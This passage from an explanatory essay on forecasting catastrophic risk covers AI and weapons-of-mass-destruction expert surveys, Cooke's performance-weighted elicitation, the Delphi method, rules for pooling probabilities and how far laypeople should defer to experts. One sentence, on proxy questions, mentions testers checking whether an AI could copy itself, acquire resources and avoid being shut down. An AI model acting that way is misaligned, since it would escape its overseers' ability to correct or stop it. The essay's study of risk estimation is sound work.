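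A survey after the tournament suggests that the superforecasters saw less danger than the experts only partly because they underestimated the technology. Among the superforecasters who took it, the median chance of extinction from AI by 2100 had been 0.225%. When asked to assume that AI able to replace human labour would exist by 2070, they raised it to 1%. The experts went from 2% to 6% on the same assumption. So even when both groups assumed very capable AI, the experts thought it six times as dangerous. The two groups seem to have disagreed mostly about what such AI would do, which is hard to judge from test scores.

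### Later forecasts about AI

The same institute began LEAP, its regular panel of AI experts, in 2025, when forecasters had three more years of evidence. In an early round, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would substantially assist in solving a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are seven mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar prize, and only one had been solved at the time. In November 2026, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the remaining six.

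The proof does not make a 60% forecast wrong, but it came surprisingly early, after little more than a year. A 60% chance spread evenly over 15 years is about 6% a year, and most of the panel presumably thought the 2030s likelier than 2026. The panel had also disagreed widely, with the most optimistic quarter giving at least 81% and the least optimistic quarter 30% or less. The proof was 2.7 times as likely under a forecast of 81% as under one of 30%, which is some evidence that the optimists were better forecasters but not enough to show it by itself.

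LEAP's experts have made clearer mistakes about test scores. In late 2025 they forecast the best score on the hardest part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute reports in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* that the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, five years ahead of the median forecast. A reader pointed out that this meant solving five problems out of fifteen, so a little luck could have made a big difference to the score.

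The panel has also forecast the length of the software tasks that AI models can complete 80% of the time. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates this length in the hours a human expert would need. In April 2026 the longest was 1.5 hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year and the median superforecaster 3.5. The median expert did not expect eight-hour tasks until 2030. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which was nearly all the growth the panel had expected by the end of the year. Several more capable models have come out since, so the forecasts were very probably too low.

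These misses might suggest that everyone underestimates AI, but another group did much better. Epoch AI, a research organisation, reviewed the forecasts that 421 people had made for the end of 2025 in a survey by the AI Digest, a website about AI progress:

| Measure | When they forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts score 1) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
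| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 55%, then 72% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who named technology as the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

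Where the table gives two starting values, the second includes o3, a stronger OpenAI model that appeared while the survey was open.

The forecasters were almost exactly right about RE-Bench and FrontierMath and slightly too optimistic about SWE-Bench. Their other forecasts were less accurate. They expected about half the revenue that the companies were making by the end of the year, and they expected the public to become much more worried than it did. OpenAI also raised its rating of its models' potential to help make biological, chemical and similar weapons from "medium" to "high", which the forecasters had given only a 30% chance.

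Most of these people had heard about the survey through the AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X, and half of them expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. People who expect rapid progress will look like good forecasters in a year of rapid progress, but those who expected such machines by 2030 were slightly less accurate than those who expected them later, though chance could explain the difference. Their task was also easier than the tournament's, since they forecast one year ahead instead of three and could start from recent scores.

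People who follow AI closely can forecast fairly well how AI systems will score on tests next year. They are worse at forecasting how AI will affect the world, and estimates of catastrophic risk are forecasts of such effects.

### Why a quiet decade proves so little

In late 2004 and early 2005, US Senator Richard Lugar sent questions about weapons of mass destruction to 132 national security specialists. Eighty-five replied, including former cabinet members and weapons inspectors. Seventy-nine of them estimated the probability of "an attack involving a nuclear explosion" somewhere in the world within ten years. Their mean estimate was 29.2% and their median was 20% (Lugar 2005, *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses*).

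No such attack happened, but that is only weak evidence that the experts' 29% estimate was too high. Suppose somebody else had put the risk at 5%. The chance of a decade without an attack was 95% if the risk was 5%, and 71% if it was 29%. The quiet decade therefore favours the lower estimate by a ratio of 0.95 to 0.71, or about 1.3. A reader who had found the two estimates equally plausible in 2005 should have given the lower one a 57% chance of being the better estimate in 2015. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take about ten quiet decades in a row, if the risk stayed the same throughout.

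The experts' average five-year estimates for the four kinds of attack in the survey were between 16% and 27%, so by those estimates each kind would probably not happen. In 2009, after four years without any of the attacks, a post on the blog Arms Control Wonk mistakenly said that 2010 would have to be "a very gruesome year" for the estimates to be valid.

Four of the experts wrongly said that a nuclear attack within ten years was certain. Scouras points out in *Framing the Questions* that the answers ranged from 0 to 100%, with a standard deviation of about 26 percentage points. Whatever the true probability was, most of the experts must have been far from it. He thinks this disagreement was the survey's most important result, although the report emphasised the average.

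The survey also asked about other attacks over the next ten years. The mean estimates were 33% for a major biological attack by terrorists, 31% for a chemical one and 40% for a radioactive "dirty bomb" that affected a large part of a city. *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Booker, Baxter and Scouras, 2024) reports that none of these attacks has happened either. (Sarin killed hundreds of people near Damascus in 2013, but the question was about terrorists, and most investigators blamed the Syrian government.) Lugar suggested that the answers implied a combined risk of up to 70% over ten years, which would leave a 30% chance of a decade without any of the four kinds of attack. A combined estimate of 10% would have implied a 90% chance, so the outcome favours that lower estimate by 3 to 1. This is better evidence than the nuclear question alone provides,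 but it is far from proof.

The best evidence that these experts were too pessimistic comes from their answers to a rarely quoted question. Lugar asked how many more countries would acquire nuclear weapons, and the median answer was two within five years, four within ten and six within twenty. Only North Korea has done so, testing its first bomb in 2006. Of the 77 people who answered the ten-year question, only eight said fewer than two, as did three of the 63 who answered the twenty-year question. One outcome tests these forecasts much better than it tests a probability of attack, because we can measure how far the predicted number of countries was from the actual number.

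Lugar had chosen experts whose opinions he valued, and wrote that he did not mean the survey to be a scientific poll. He wanted more attention for efforts to stop such weapons from spreading. Nearly 80% of the experts thought their own country was spending too little on this, and none thought it was spending too much. Booker and colleagues found that most documents that cite the survey present its numbers at face value, despite his warning.

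Estimates of smaller risks are harder to check. It takes about 330 trials in which nothing happens to favour an estimate of 0.1% over one of 1% by 20 to 1. An engineer who forecasts failures in thousands of valves can check whether about 1% of the valves given a 1% risk fail. Nobody can do this for human extinction. If humanity survives to 2100, that will favour the tournament superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% over the AI experts' 3% by less than 1.03 to 1. If AI has killed everyone by then, nobody will be left to compare the estimates.

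Near misses can provide some of the feedback that disasters don't, as the damaged seals did before Challenger, but only if people hear about them. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the captain of a Soviet submarine reportedly ordered his crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo against American ships, and another officer talked him out of it. Scouras notes that this became public only in 2002. Until then, anyone who estimated the risk of nuclear war from the known close calls left out what may have been the closest one.

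Another approach is to look for events in the next few years that should change people's minds about the distant future. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that such proxies are hard to find. The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried ones, all specialists, gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. Together they looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their estimates the most. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, they expected the answer to narrow the roughly 20-point gap between them by about one percentage point.

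## Can experts' estimates be tested and combined to give better ones?

Analysts can't yet check forecasts for 2100, but they can judge which experts to trust by testing them on questions whose answers are easier to check. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands, developed the best-known way of doing this in the 1980s. It is a form of expert elicitation, a structured procedure for getting probabilities from a small group of specialists. Scientists have used Cooke's method to assess nuclear accidents, food poisoning and the long volcanic eruption on the Caribbean island of Montserrat.

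### Cooke's classical model

In Cooke's "classical model", experts first answer some test questions from their own field, traditionally about ten. The analyst knows the answers, or soon will, but the experts do not. For example, ice specialists estimated how much ice Iceland's nine main ice caps had gained or lost in 2009–10.

For each quantity, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high value. The true value should have a 5% chance of being below the low value, a 50% chance of being below the middle one and a 95% chance of being below the high one. The low and high values therefore form a 90% range.

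Suppose two engineers, Nora and Omar, answer ten test questions about dams:

| Where the true value fell | Expected | Nora | Omar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the low value | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Between the low and middle values | 4.5 | 4 | 3 |
| Between the middle and high values | 4.5 | 4 | 3 |
| Above the high value | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |

Nora's ranges missed the true value twice, and Omar's missed it four times. To score their calibration, the analyst calculates this quantity for each row and adds up the four results:

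2 × observed × ln(observed / expected)

The total is 0.89 for Nora and 6.22 for Omar. The analyst then uses a chi-squared test with three degrees of freedom to find the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. That probability is the expert's calibration score, which is 0.83 for Nora and 0.10 for Omar.

An expert could get a good calibration score by giving uselessly wide ranges, so Cooke also scores how informative the ranges are. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) sets out the calculation. For each question, the analyst takes the shortest interval that contains all the experts' values and the true one, and extends it by 10% at each end. An expert's three values divide this interval into four parts. If p is the probability the expert gives to a part and r is that part's share of the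 interval's length, the information score is the sum of p × ln(p/r) over the four parts, averaged over the questions. If Nora scores 0.6 and Omar scores 1.2, Omar's ranges are roughly half as wide as Nora's.

Each expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores. The product is about 0.50 for Nora and 0.12 for Omar, so she gets 80% of the weight and he gets 20%. If Nora gives a 10% chance that a dam will need major repairs within twenty years, and Omar gives a 40% chance, the combined estimate is 16% (0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 40%). With equal weights it would be 25%.

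Calibration usually affects an expert's weight far more than information does. If Omar had missed six times, three on each side, instead of four, his calibration score would have been about 0.002 and his weight less than 1%. Analysts also set a minimum calibration score and ignore anyone below it. With such a minimum, experts get the most weight in the long run by stating what they really believe.

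### Do the weights help?

Most experts do badly on the test questions. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) reviewed 49 studies with 530 experts, about three-quarters of whom had calibration scores below 0.05. Some of them may have been better calibrated than their scores suggest, because test questions are often related and a single surprise can make a well-calibrated expert miss several at once. In simulations with related questions, Calleo found that the usual test could reject up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts, when it should have rejected 5%. In three real studies, the 18 to 21 test questions were equivalent to only about 11 to 13 independent ones.

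Analysts seldom learn the answers to the real questions, so they check the weights by cross-validation. They set the weights using about 80% of the test questions, test the weighted combination on the rest, and repeat this for every split. By this measure, performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, had earlier analyzed 33 of these studies and found that performance weights did better in 26.

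A win here means a higher product of calibration and information. On calibration alone, the performance-weighted combinations scored slightly worse, averaging 0.43 against 0.54 for equal weights. Both are close to the 0.5 that a perfectly calibrated source would average. The performance-weighted combinations won because their ranges were much narrower.

Performance weights are less helpful for the accuracy of a single best estimate. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The answer was 200. The experts' medians averaged 533, but the median of their combined probability distributions was close to 200, with or without performance weights. Across all the studies, averaging medians typically gave 1.46 times the error of combining distributions with equal weights, and 1.65 times the error of combining them with performance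 weights. So combining distributions with equal weights cut the error by about 32%, and performance weights cut the remaining error by only another 12%.

Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe, who study group judgement, argued in 2015 that weighting experts' estimates was unlikely to bring significant benefits because analysts cannot measure expertise reliably enough. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) reports Bolger and Rowe's calculation that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements. Cooke replied in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015) that they had ignored extensive public data on how experts perform.

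Cooke and colleagues later used those data to test whether the differences between experts are just luck. They shuffled the answers to each question among the members of a panel, a thousand times for each of the 49 studies. If luck explained the differences, the real panels should have scored about the same as the shuffled ones. But in 20 studies, the real panel had a higher average calibration score than 95% of its shuffled versions, and luck would have produced only two or three such cases. This is strong evidence that some experts are consistently better than others at the test questions, though it doesn't show that ten questions are enough to identify them.

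Early cross-validation studies, which left out one question at a time, gave mixed results. One found that performance weights did significantly better than equal weights, but two others found no significant difference. Colson and Cooke argue that this method is biased against performance weights. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of landing heads, another gives it a 20% chance, and ten tosses produce five heads and five tails. The experts deserve equal weight. But if the analyst leaves out one of the tails, the first expert seems to deserve four times the weight of the second, and the combined chance of tails drops from 50% to 32%. The same happens whichever toss is left out, so performance weights always do worse than equal weights on that toss. This is a good objection to the early studies, but if a single toss can change the weights so much, weights from ten test questions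 may also depend a good deal on luck.

Cooke invented the method and co-wrote both of the large reviews that support it. A more independent test came from the forecasting tournament that US intelligence funded from 2011. In *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, Hanea, McBride and colleagues applied Cooke's weights to one of their groups and found a slight improvement that was not statistically significant. They had already chosen the members of this group for their good records, so there was less room for weighting to improve the group's estimates.

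### Twenty-two experts on melting ice

Ice sheets are well suited to expert elicitation because computer models do not yet represent them well and the IPCC has struggled to quantify their faster changes. For *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (2019), Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues brought together 22 specialists at two-day workshops in Washington and near London in early 2018. The experts discussed the questions as a group but answered them privately. The team excluded the answers of two experts who had misunderstood what some of the numbers meant.

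The experts answered 16 test questions, then estimated how snowfall, melting and the flow of ice into the sea would change in Greenland, West Antarctica and East Antarctica. They also judged whether extremes would occur together. For example, each expert estimated how likely melting was to exceed their 95% value if ice flow in Greenland did. Taking these links into account raised the estimates by roughly 15%.

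Only eight of the experts had calibration scores above the team's minimum of 0.01, and the results come from those eight. The team then added standard projections for other causes of sea-level rise, such as the expansion of warming water:

| Rise by 2100 | Median | 17–83% range | 5–95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ice sheets, 2°C of warming | 26 cm | 12–53 cm | 3–81 cm |
| Ice sheets, 5°C of warming | 51 cm | 22–112 cm | 7–178 cm |
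| All causes, 2°C of warming | 69 cm | 49–98 cm | 36–126 cm |
| All causes, 5°C of warming | 111 cm | 79–174 cm | 62–238 cm |

The IPCC's later projections were lower. In 2021 it gave a likely range for sea-level rise by 2100 of 63 to 101 cm under very high emissions, with warming of about 4.4°C, and 32 to 62 cm under low emissions, with warming of about 1.8°C. These slightly cooler scenarios explain a little of the difference. More of it arises because the IPCC's likely range covers only processes that it thought it understood reasonably well. The IPCC added that it could not rule out a rise approaching 2 metres, but it had used the elicitation as one of its sources for the less certain projections, so this is not independent confirmation of the experts' high estimates.

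The experts were more uncertain than those in a similar study in 2012. Bamber and colleagues suggest that recent research had led them to take possible instabilities more seriously, including a hypothesis that tall ice cliffs in Antarctica could collapse under their own weight. That is a reasonable response to new evidence, but if the hypothesis is wrong, many of the high estimates may be wrong for the same reason. Giving some experts more weight than others cannot correct an error that the whole panel shares.

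The minimum score that optimised the combination's own score would have left only two experts. The team chose a lower minimum so that both workshops would be represented, which made the ranges moderately wider. When Cooke and colleagues cross-validated the study with optimised weights, they found that seven experts' weights varied between zero and 100% depending on which 13 of the 16 questions they used. The published combination of eight experts was much more stable, and removing any one question or expert had little effect on its scores.

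### The Delphi method

The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed during the Cold War, is meant to improve experts' opinions rather than weight them, as Cooke's method does. *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups* (Bolger, Rowe and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure. Experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, which makes it harder for a senior or talkative member to dominate. A facilitator then sends them a summary of the group's answers, sometimes with the reasons behind them, and the experts answer again. The rounds continue until the answers stop changing much. At the end, the facilitator usually takes a mean or median, as in the Delphi study of AI risks.

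Experts' answers generally move closer together after they see the group's, but this doesn't prove that anyone has learned anything. Suppose three experts estimate a quantity at 10, 20 and 60, and the true value is 40. If they all see the mean, 30, and adopt it, their average error falls from about 23 to 10, and each expert becomes more accurate. But the group's estimate is still 30, and its members now appear to agree.

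To tell whether experts are learning or just conforming, a researcher can include questions with known answers and see whether the group's average moves towards the truth. The researcher can also look at who changed their mind. If experts are learning, those furthest from the truth should move most, even when they were in the majority, whereas if they are conforming, those furthest from the group will move most, even when they were right. Some experts should answer twice without any feedback, because people may improve just by thinking again.

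Hanea and colleagues did part of this in the forecasting tournament. Their participants made private estimates, discussed them online and then made a second, anonymous estimate. Most of those who changed their estimates moved towards what happened, and people who were more active in the discussions tended to be more accurate. But the study had no comparison group that answered twice without discussion, and the active people may have been more diligent anyway. Participants also became more confident after the discussion, whether or not they had been active, so seeing other people's answers may have been enough to reassure them.

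Anonymity doesn't remove the pressure to agree. Bolger and Wright, in *Improving the Delphi process*, warn that consensus still seems to influence panellists strongly, and that panellists may treat confidence as a sign of status although it is a poor guide to expertise. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* reports Delphi-style experiments in which people influenced one another substantially even on purely logical questions. Groups did badly on tricky questions, which people tend to answer confidently but wrongly. Most of the learning came from participants who had said they were undecided.

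A Delphi panel is most useful when its members know different things and can explain them. If they all rely on the same mistaken assumption, further rounds will probably make them more confident in it. Asking members for their reasons as well as their estimates gives a careful reader some chance of noticing the mistake.

### One number from many

An analyst usually has to combine several probabilities into one. Suppose three experts put the chance of a disaster at 1%, 5% and 20%. The mean is 8.7% and the median is 5%. A third method is to average the experts' log odds. The odds are the chance that the disaster happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and taking their logarithm gives a scale on which independent pieces of evidence add up. Averaging the log odds is the same as taking the geometric mean of the odds. Here the odds are 1 to 99, 1 to 19 and 1 to 4, and the cube root of their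 product is about 1 to 19.6, or a probability of 4.9%.

The median and the geometric mean of odds are almost the same in this case, but they respond very differently if the most optimistic expert says one in a million instead of 1%:

| Rule | 1%, 5%, 20% | One in a million, 5%, 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 8.7% | 8.3% |
| Median | 5% | 5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 4.9% | 0.24% |

The mean makes sense if the experts rely on rival theories and the analyst thinks each is equally likely to be right. It also preserves a minority's warning. If one expert in three says 20%, the mean will be above 6% whatever the others say. But when the risk is small, a single careless high answer can dominate the mean.

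The median suits large surveys, where some people will misread the question or type the wrong number. But it doesn't reflect how extreme the other answers are. If the most worried of the three experts said 90% instead of 20%, the median would still be 5%.

The geometric mean of odds is defensible when the experts have similar evidence and differ mainly in how they judge its strength. It also fits well with Bayes's rule. If all three experts see new evidence that multiplies their odds by four, their pooled odds are also multiplied by four, which is not true of the arithmetic mean. But as the table shows, one person who is far too sure of safety can pull the estimate down, and a single answer of zero makes the result zero.

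Combining experts' ranges also requires care. Cooke and colleagues imagine one expert whose 90% range is 0 to 1 and another whose range is 10 to 11. Averaging the endpoints gives a range of 5 to 6, which both experts consider unlikely. Averaging their probability distributions instead gives weight to both original ranges. Colson and Cooke found that averaging endpoints produced badly overconfident results in many real studies.

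Forecasters sometimes push a group's average further from 50%, which they call "extremizing". Suppose a claim starts at even odds, and two experts each have a separate piece of evidence that raises it to 75%, or odds of 3 to 1. Someone with both pieces should have odds of 9 to 1, or 90%, but the average of the two estimates is only 75%. Pushing the average up corrects for this. If both experts had read the same report, there would be only one piece of evidence, and 75% would be right.

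For rare dangers, moving the average estimate away from 50% can shift it the wrong way. Suppose two experts both start at 1%, and each finds separate evidence that raises their estimate to 5%. Combining the evidence gives about 22%, but extremizing the average of 5% would push it towards zero. An analyst should instead move the average away from the experts' shared starting point, and only if the experts have different reasons for leaving it.

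### From test questions to unprecedented events

Cross-validation shows that skill on some test questions carries over to others of the same kind, but it cannot show that the skill carries over to the real questions. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that it might not if the differences between experts are specific to the test. This problem is greatest for events that nobody has observed. *Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions* makes this point about sea level. Knowing the recent record of Greenland's ice, for example, does not show that an expert can predict the collapse of an Antarctic ice sheet.

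The Montserrat volcano was a much easier case because scientists repeated the elicitation more than seventy times over 14 years, asking about the same hazards as conditions changed. For a catastrophe caused by AI, the obvious test questions would be about next year's benchmark scores or company revenues. But in the persuasion tournament, people's accuracy on short-run questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of the risk by 2100.

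Testing can still identify experts whose ranges are far too narrow, and someone overconfident about last year's measurements is unlikely to be more careful about the next century. But analysts should publish the equally weighted result alongside the performance-weighted one, because the choice of weights can greatly change the estimate. In a pilot study before the 2018 workshops, nine ice specialists estimated how much the ice sheets would raise sea level by 2100 with 3°C of warming. The mean was 62 cm with equal weights and 34 cm with performance weights, which kept only two of the nine experts.

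## How far should a non-expert move towards the experts' estimate?

Even when an expert panel is well run, its readers still have to decide how far to move towards its estimate. Suppose a patient thinks a new drug is almost certainly harmless, and her doctor says it has a 5% chance of damaging her liver. She could adopt the doctor's figure, ignore it or choose one in between. Philosophers mostly argue about whether her own reasons should count at all, while statisticians mostly argue about how much weight they should get.

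### Replace your reasons, or add to them?

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski thinks the patient should believe what the doctor believes and stop relying on her own reasons, a view called preemption. Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, explains it with Zagzebski's example of a driver at a red light. The driver may be in a hurry, and may also fear a fine, but stops because the law requires it, without weighing these other reasons. In the same way, the patient still has her own reasons but doesn't use them. Zagzebski thinks this is justified if the patient conscientiously judges that she is more likely to reach the truth by believing the doctor than by working it out herself.

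The main argument for preemption comes from Joseph Raz, a philosopher of law. Suppose the doctor and the patient each answer 100 yes-or-no questions about drugs. The doctor gets 90 right and the patient 70. They disagree on 30 questions, and the doctor is right on 25 of those. If the patient always adopts the doctor's answer, she will also get 90 right. If she sticks to her own answer in six of the disagreements, she can expect to be right once and wrong five times, which would lower her score to 86.

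Lackey replies that the patient could do better by following the doctor except when she is certain that the doctor is wrong. If she is certain in four of the 30 disagreements and right in three of those four, her score would rise to 92. So Raz's argument works only if the opinions a layperson is certain of are no more reliable than her other opinions. Lackey adds that the patient could follow the doctor every time without setting any reasons aside, because the doctor's word outweighs them all.

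Her deeper worry is that preemption leaves people with no defence against a bad authority. Someone who grew up among white supremacists may conscientiously judge that the group's leaders are the best guides to the truth. If two authorities contradict each other, a believer in preemption can't weigh one against the other. People who lose faith in an authority may have little other evidence, because they saw no need to collect it.

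Zagzebski answers that an outrageous claim can show that the speaker is not an authority. If a doctor prescribes 4,000 pills an hour for life, the patient should trust her own view of the pills more than her view of the doctor. Lackey objects that the prescription seems outrageous only in light of everything else the patient knows, which "just sounds like weighing". In *Trust in Others and Self-Trust*, a reply to other critics, Zagzebski (2017) argued that the only test of a belief is whether it survives conscientious reflection on everything in a person's mind, now and in the future. This test gives a cult member some chance of escape, but in a sufficiently closed group a false belief could pass it for a lifetime.

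Grundmann, in *Preemptive Authority*, defends a narrower version, in which an expert's judgement displaces only reasons that fall within the expert's own subject. Presumably the patient can still reject the 4,000 pills, since it takes no medical training to see that nobody can swallow more than one pill a second. Within the expert's subject, though, Grundmann thinks that a strong feeling that the expert is wrong is weak evidence. For example, if a rope tied tightly around the equator were made 12 metres longer, it could stand 1.9 metres off the ground all the way round, though most people feel sure that the gap would be close to zero. The patient should therefore be wary of her four certainties, unless they are about something like her own medical history.

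Lackey prefers to treat experts as advisors, whose testimony is strong evidence but never the only evidence. Jurors treat expert witnesses this way, especially when each side has called its own. Her view suits estimates of risk better than preemption does, because readers often face several groups of experts with different answers, and may know something about how each group reached its answer.

### Knowing more and reasoning better

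Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, asked what complete deference would mean for probabilities. He defers to his local weather forecaster, so if she gives a 60% chance of rain, he does too. In general, to treat an advisor as an expert about a claim H is to follow this rule, whatever value x takes:

P(H, given that the advisor's probability for H is x) = x

Suppose Elga has secretly been seeding the clouds, and a forecaster who doesn't know this gives a 5% chance of rain. He still trusts her reasoning, so he should adopt the probability she would give if she knew about the seeding. Elga calls an advisor treated this way a "guru".

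Hall (2004), *Two mistakes about credence and chance*, similarly distinguishes experts who deserve deference because they know more from experts who deserve it because they are better at judging what the evidence supports. If the patient's mother reacted badly to a similar drug, the patient has information that the doctor lacks, and the best response is to tell the doctor and ask again. If the doctor has all the facts but is bad with probabilities, more information won't help. AI researchers know far more than most people about AI systems, but this doesn't make them good at estimating the probability of an unprecedented disaster. Superforecasters have shown that they are good with probabilities, but they may know less about the systems.

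Elga thinks complete deference is rarely reasonable. If his forecaster became confident that it would rain eggplants tomorrow, he would conclude that she had gone mad. People also can't be certain that they have picked a good advisor.

Elga also argues that if you think someone is as likely as you are to be right about a question, you should give their answer the same weight as yours. If you and a friend judged the winners of a long series of close horse races, and you were 70% confident of being right each time you disagreed, you would eventually become sure that you were the better judge, without ever learning who won. He calls this absurd. By the same reasoning, a reader who has never worried about AI shouldn't decide that AI researchers are unreliable just because their median answer in a survey was 5%.

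Elga's view has a large loophole, however. He accepts that on a question like abortion, two friends may already disagree about so many related matters that neither thinks the other is as likely as they are to be right. A reader who thinks that AI researchers are wrong about what intelligence is, or about how companies behave, could use the same excuse to dismiss their estimates of the risk.

### The panel as an imperfect instrument

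In 1974 the decision analyst Peter Morris proposed that a decision-maker treat an expert's probability as data, like a gauge reading, and the statistician Dennis Lindley later developed the idea. A survey of the field, Valsecchi's *Learning from Experts* (2008), describes the task as incorporating the expert's stated opinion into one's own beliefs consistently. The resulting estimate can differ from the expert's. In an example from *Local Trust*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Alice is clearly the better forecaster and gives a 75% chance of rain, but the listener's best estimate after hearing this is 70%.

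The calculation is simplest with natural log odds, where adding one unit multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The reader needs to decide how far off their own starting estimate might be (the spread) and how far off the panel's might be (the error), both as standard deviations in log odds. If both uncertainties follow a bell curve and are unrelated to each other, Bayes's rule gives an average weighted by precision, which is one divided by the square of the standard deviation:

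new log odds = (own log odds / spread² + panel's log odds / error²) / (1 / spread² + 1 / error²)

Suppose Maya thinks there is a 0.1% chance of some catastrophe this century, which is −6.91 in log odds. Her spread is 2, so she thinks there is about a two-thirds chance that the best possible estimate is between 0.014% and 0.73%. A panel's median is 5%, or −2.94. If she assigns the panel's estimate an error of 1, her view has a precision of 0.25 and the panel's has 1, so the panel gets 80% of the weight. Her new log odds are −3.74, a probability of about 2.3%. If she assigns it an error of 3, the panel gets only 31% of the weight, and she ends up at about 0.3%.

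| Panel's error | Its odds are typically wrong by a factor of | Weight on the panel | Maya's new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 94% | 4.0% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 80% | 2.3% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 50% | 0.7% |
| 3 | 20 | 31% | 0.3% |
| 5 | 150 | 14% | 0.2% |

Leo starts at 30%, also with a spread of 2. If the panel's error is 1, he comes down to about 7%, and the gap between his estimate and Maya's shrinks from a factor of 300 to a factor of about three. If the error is 3, he comes down only to 18%, more than fifty times Maya's revised estimate. Much of the public argument about a survey is about the size of this error, although people seldom put a number on it.

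Other rules for combining estimates can give very wrong answers when the risk is small. *A new heuristic to update on the credences of others* recommends a rule that in effect multiplies people's odds together. Applied to Maya's 0.1% and the panel's 5%, it gives 0.005%, so hearing the experts' higher estimate would make her less worried. The rule treats any probability below 50% as evidence against the danger, which makes sense only if 50% is the natural starting estimate.

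Roussos (2020), in *Expert deference as a belief revision schema*, objects to the Bayesian method itself. Suppose a weather app gives a 30% chance that a hurricane will hit London on Thursday. Most Londoners have never considered the possibility, so they have no prior to update. He asks why a prior should matter even if they had one, since they know nothing about hurricanes. The method also requires people to work out in advance how they would respond to every report that every expert might make, which no real person could do. He prefers a model in which people adopt a trusted expert's probability as their own.

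The formula can meet the objection about ignorance, because someone who knows nothing about a subject should have a very wide spread. If their spread were 10 and the panel's error were 1, the panel would get 99% of the weight, so they would defer almost completely. Roussos also points out that deferring to an expert means treating the expert as calibrated. That is reasonable for rain forecasts, but nobody has been able to check AI researchers' 5% estimate.

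### How wrong might the panel be?

The best guide to the error in an expert estimate is how far off similar experts have been. NASA's managers were off by about 7 units of log odds on the risk of the space shuttle, and the engineers who said 1 in 100 were off by about 0.4. For a kind of disaster that has never happened, the reader has to use the error from the most similar subject with a track record, and should increase it because the subjects differ.

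Averaging more experts' estimates reduces the error only up to a point, because experts' errors are correlated. If individual errors have a standard deviation of 3 and a correlation of 0.1, the average of thousands of estimates still has an error with a standard deviation of about 0.95 (3 × √0.1). With a correlation of 0.5, it is about 2.1. The higher correlation seems more plausible for unprecedented dangers, because most experts have read the same few arguments.

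Question wording is another source of error. Differently worded questions in the AI Impacts survey gave medians of 5% and 10%, which are only about 0.75 units apart, but the "1 in X" format lowered college graduates' estimates by almost 14 units. A reader who shares Katja Grace's doubts about the "1 in X" result might allow 1 unit of error for wording, while one who doesn't would need to allow much more.

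Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. Someone who allows 2 units for shared assumptions, 2 for wording and 1 for who chose to answer should therefore give the panel an error of 3 (the square root of 4 + 4 + 1). The result is rough, but calculating it forces the reader to say which flaws in the survey matter and by how much. Dismissing the 5% entirely because of the question's wording implies that the wording error is very large.

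These errors are equally likely to make the panel's figure too high or too low. A reader who thinks that worried people were more likely to answer should first lower the panel's figure, then decide how uncertain the corrected figure is.

### Counting the same experts twice

Maya's 0.1% must be her estimate from before she heard from the experts. Suppose she reads about the survey, moves to 2.3%, and then reads a second article about the same survey. If she treats the second article as new evidence with an error of 1, she will move to 3.3%. After ten such articles she will be at 4.6% and very sure of it, although she has seen only one result.

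In practice the mistake is harder to spot. Most people who have an opinion about climate change or nuclear power got much of it from experts, through school, newspapers or friends. If Maya started at 3% because she had once heard that "scientists are worried", her estimate already includes part of the panel's opinion.

Elga sets beliefs aside by asking what a person would think without the disputed reasoning, even if they never actually thought it. Maya could similarly ask what she would believe about the danger if she knew the basic facts but had never heard an expert's opinion of it. If she can't answer, she should leave her estimate alone unless the new survey surprises her, because a survey that matches what she already assumed experts believed gives her little reason to change it.

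The problem also arises between panels. If a new committee has read the old survey, its estimate partly reflects the survey's, and a reader who updates fully on both will give the old respondents too much weight.

### When two qualified groups disagree

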